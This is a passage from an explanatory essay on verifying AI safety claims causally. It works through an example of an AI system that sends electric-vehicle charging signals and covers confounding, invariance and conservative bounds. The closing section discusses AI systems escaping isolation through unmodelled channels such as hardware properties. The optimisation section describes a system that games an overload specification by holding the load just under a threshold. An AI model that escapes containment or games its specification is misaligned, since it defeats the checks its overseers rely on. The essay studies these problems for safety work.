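| Causal sufficiency | No two variables in the model have a hidden common cause | Certain patterns of independence, or a violated Verma constraint | Nothing in the data; only knowledge of the mechanism |
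| Markov blanket | Once the load is known, nothing else affects overloads | More overloads at the same load on hot evenings | For recorded variables, tests with enough data; for the rest, physics |
| Markov state | Once the current state is known, earlier evenings add nothing | Overloads that cluster more than the model predicts | Knowledge of everything that persists, including wear |
| Strong exogeneity | Past overloads and signals do not change the share of automatic neighbourhoods | A share that rises after regular signals | Nothing exactly; an experiment can limit the rate of change |
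| Super exogeneity | The overload risks stay the same under the new policy | A change in these risks when the policy changes | Tests of the same policy, within their margin of error |
| Exogenous state | Signals do not affect the weather | A change in temperature after randomised signals | Physics |

The charging model fails several of these tests. Its load is not a Markov blanket because of the weather, and its habits are not strongly exogenous because of the signals. But the auditor does not need every claim in the table. A specification for single evenings does not require a Markov state, and causal sufficiency is unnecessary if the back-door criterion holds. Weak exogeneity and the back-door criterion are the only claims the utility can make true by how it builds the system.

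### Removing confounding by design

Human operators may not write down all their reasons, but a utility can log everything a program receives. Suppose the charging system's signal depends only on logged inputs and random numbers. U can still influence the inputs, for example through a meter reading, but any path from U to the signal through the signal's causes must pass through a logged input. The inputs also come before the signal, so they are not its descendants, and together they satisfy the back-door criterion.

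A complete log is not enough by itself, however. If the system always makes the same choice for the same inputs, there are no cases to compare, and positivity fails. The utility can solve this by randomising some of the signals and logging the probability of each one. These probabilities can even replace the inputs in the analysis. For example, if the old operators had logged only their probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, an analyst could have divided each overload on a signal evening by the probability of that signal:

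0.5 × (0.8 × 0.02) / 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.20) / 0.2 = 11%.

This gives the correct risk even though U is not in the log. Statisticians call the method inverse probability weighting. It is particularly useful for AI systems that read text or images, whose inputs may never repeat.

Randomisation can require a lot of data. Suppose that on one evening in 20, the system ignores its own choice and tosses a coin. Every neighbourhood then gets the signal on at least 2.5% of evenings. To estimate a risk of 11% to within one percentage point, the utility needs about 3,800 evenings with a signal. If the system would otherwise never send one, that takes about 150,000 evenings in total, or five months across 1,000 neighbourhoods.

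So confounding can be removed by design, but only if the log includes the system's memory of earlier evenings and any messages from other systems. Even then, if staff can override the system, their reasons can confound the data just as the old operators' did. The method is also hardest to use where a proof of safety matters most, because nobody could responsibly randomise an output that might cause a disaster.

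### Regimes that the data do not contain

Nothing comparable is possible for invariance, because deployment may involve a policy that no trial has covered. Dalrymple and colleagues accept the general point. They expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations and say we should assume the distribution will shift.

One could object that the utility controls its own policy and can keep it within the class of interventions it has tested. If it has tested signals on up to 20% of evenings, it can cap them at 20% in the code. It can also randomise the policies themselves, sending signals often in some neighbourhoods and rarely in others for months at a time, so that the data contain more regimes.

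But a limit in the utility's code does not restrict anyone else. Suppose another company's app starts offering cheap charging on 30% of evenings, chosen independently of the utility's 20%, so that owners now see a low price on 44% of evenings. If they respond to both offers the same way, the formula for long-run risk from the retraining example, 3.8% + 14.4% × q, gives 10.1% instead of 6.7%. The utility's system has not changed, but the risk now exceeds the 8% limit. Randomising policies across neighbourhoods before the app existed could not have revealed this.

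Designers can therefore secure invariance for the system's own policy, but not for the rest of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system only for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This limits how far the world can drift between checks. The verifier still has to assume that nothing important changes before the next check, or use a bound on how fast the risk can rise.

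### Outputs chosen by optimisation

An AI system usually chooses outputs because they score well, which makes errors in the model more dangerous. Suppose the system can choose among 1,000 charging schedules, and operators have tried each one on 50 randomly chosen evenings. The true overload risk is 11% for every schedule, but about three will have had no overloads by chance. A model fitted separately to each schedule will estimate the risk of these three at zero, and a system that looks for the safest record will choose one of them. This happens even though there is no confounding and the average error over all schedules is zero.

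Fresh data solve the problem in this case because the utility can try the chosen schedule. Over another 50 evenings, it should expect five or six overloads, and the chance of seeing none again is only 0.3%.

Testing whether a variable can be left out is harder when the output that scores best under the model lies outside the logged range. Suppose the model counts an overload whenever the load exceeds 100 kilowatts, but omits transformer wear. A system rewarded for moving as much charging as possible into cheap hours may hold the load at 99 kilowatts every evening. If the old operators almost never did this, no test on their records could have had the power to detect its effect on the transformer. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of a similar problem with specifications, that a measure which tracks harm in normal situations may stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

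The verifier can respond by approving only outputs that resemble those in the data. For a single evening, this excludes nothing if the system can only send or withhold the signal, since the logs contain both. But there are about a billion ways to send or withhold the signal over 30 evenings, and the effect on wear or habits may depend on the whole sequence. The utility then has to assume that the effect depends only on something simple, such as the number of signals. So it is true that optimisation can take a system beyond the reach of any test, but it does not have to if the modeller restricts the outputs and has good reason to trust the restriction.

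### Letting U take any value

A verifier can avoid many of these claims by over-approximating U. If U can take any value, as in the earlier example of nondeterminism, the risk is at most 20%, so the verifier rejects the signal everywhere. This bound holds regardless of how habits respond to signals or where the system sends them, so U doesn't have to be independent of the signal.

The sceptic in the online discussion of guaranteed safe AI also argued that being conservative doesn't help much if the model can't distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. For example, a conservative model that couldn't tell code with an undiscovered security flaw from safe code would block all code from running.

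Measuring U makes the conservative approach more useful. If the utility knows in which neighbourhoods owners control charging themselves, the verifier can approve the signal there, at a risk of 2%, and reject it elsewhere. The approval has to expire because neighbourhoods can switch to automatic charging. If a fifth of those that haven't switched do so each month, the average risk across the approved neighbourhoods rises to 5.6% after one month and 8.5% after two. The utility would have to measure U again within two months, or sooner if the risk limit applies to each neighbourhood separately.

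Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring of this kind, with a trustworthy backup if the model appears wrong. For the charging system, the backup could be sending no signals, which has a risk of 1% or 5% depending on the type of neighbourhood. If the utility can measure only the overall share, and the system cannot select neighbourhoods by type, the signal stays within the limit as long as at most a third of neighbourhoods charge automatically.

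The 20% bound assumes that every neighbourhood is one of two types, and that the overload risk with the signal is at most 20% in both. With no assumptions about confounding, the old logs only showed that the risk was at most 52.8%. The risk could be above 20% in a third type of neighbourhood, where home batteries also charge on the signal, or in the existing types if people bought more cars or the transformers wore out. The bound also depends on the 20% having been estimated without confounding.

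Omitting another variable, such as the weather, can also break the bound. Allowing for every value of U, the verifier bounds the probability of three overloads in a row at 0.20³ = 0.8%, assuming that the overloads are independent once U is known. Suppose the risk in automatic neighbourhoods is 35% on hot evenings and 5% on cool ones, which averages 20% if half of all evenings are hot. Because the verifier uses this average, its bound fails during a heatwave, when the probability of three overloads in a row is 0.35³ = 4.3%.

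### Isolation by construction

Another approach is to build the system so that it cannot affect the omitted variables. If a charging system can only send one of two signals, a modeller need not consider whether it might alter the meters, pay owners to change their settings or mute an alarm. The model can leave out those arrows because of how the system was built. Dalrymple and colleagues propose modest versions that may be feasible soon, such as AI hardware that provably works only in a certain place or for a limited time.

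A proof of isolation also depends on a model, which may omit a channel. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which a proof about software alone does not cover. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that some of their test systems had been less isolated than they had assumed. A long period without an escape may only mean that the system has not tried the right channel. The best evidence is therefore a proof that covers the hardware as well as the software, combined with sustained attempts to break the isolation.

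Even perfect isolation would only mean that the charging system affects the world through its signals alone. Owners learn about cheap electricity from those signals, so the system can still change their habits.
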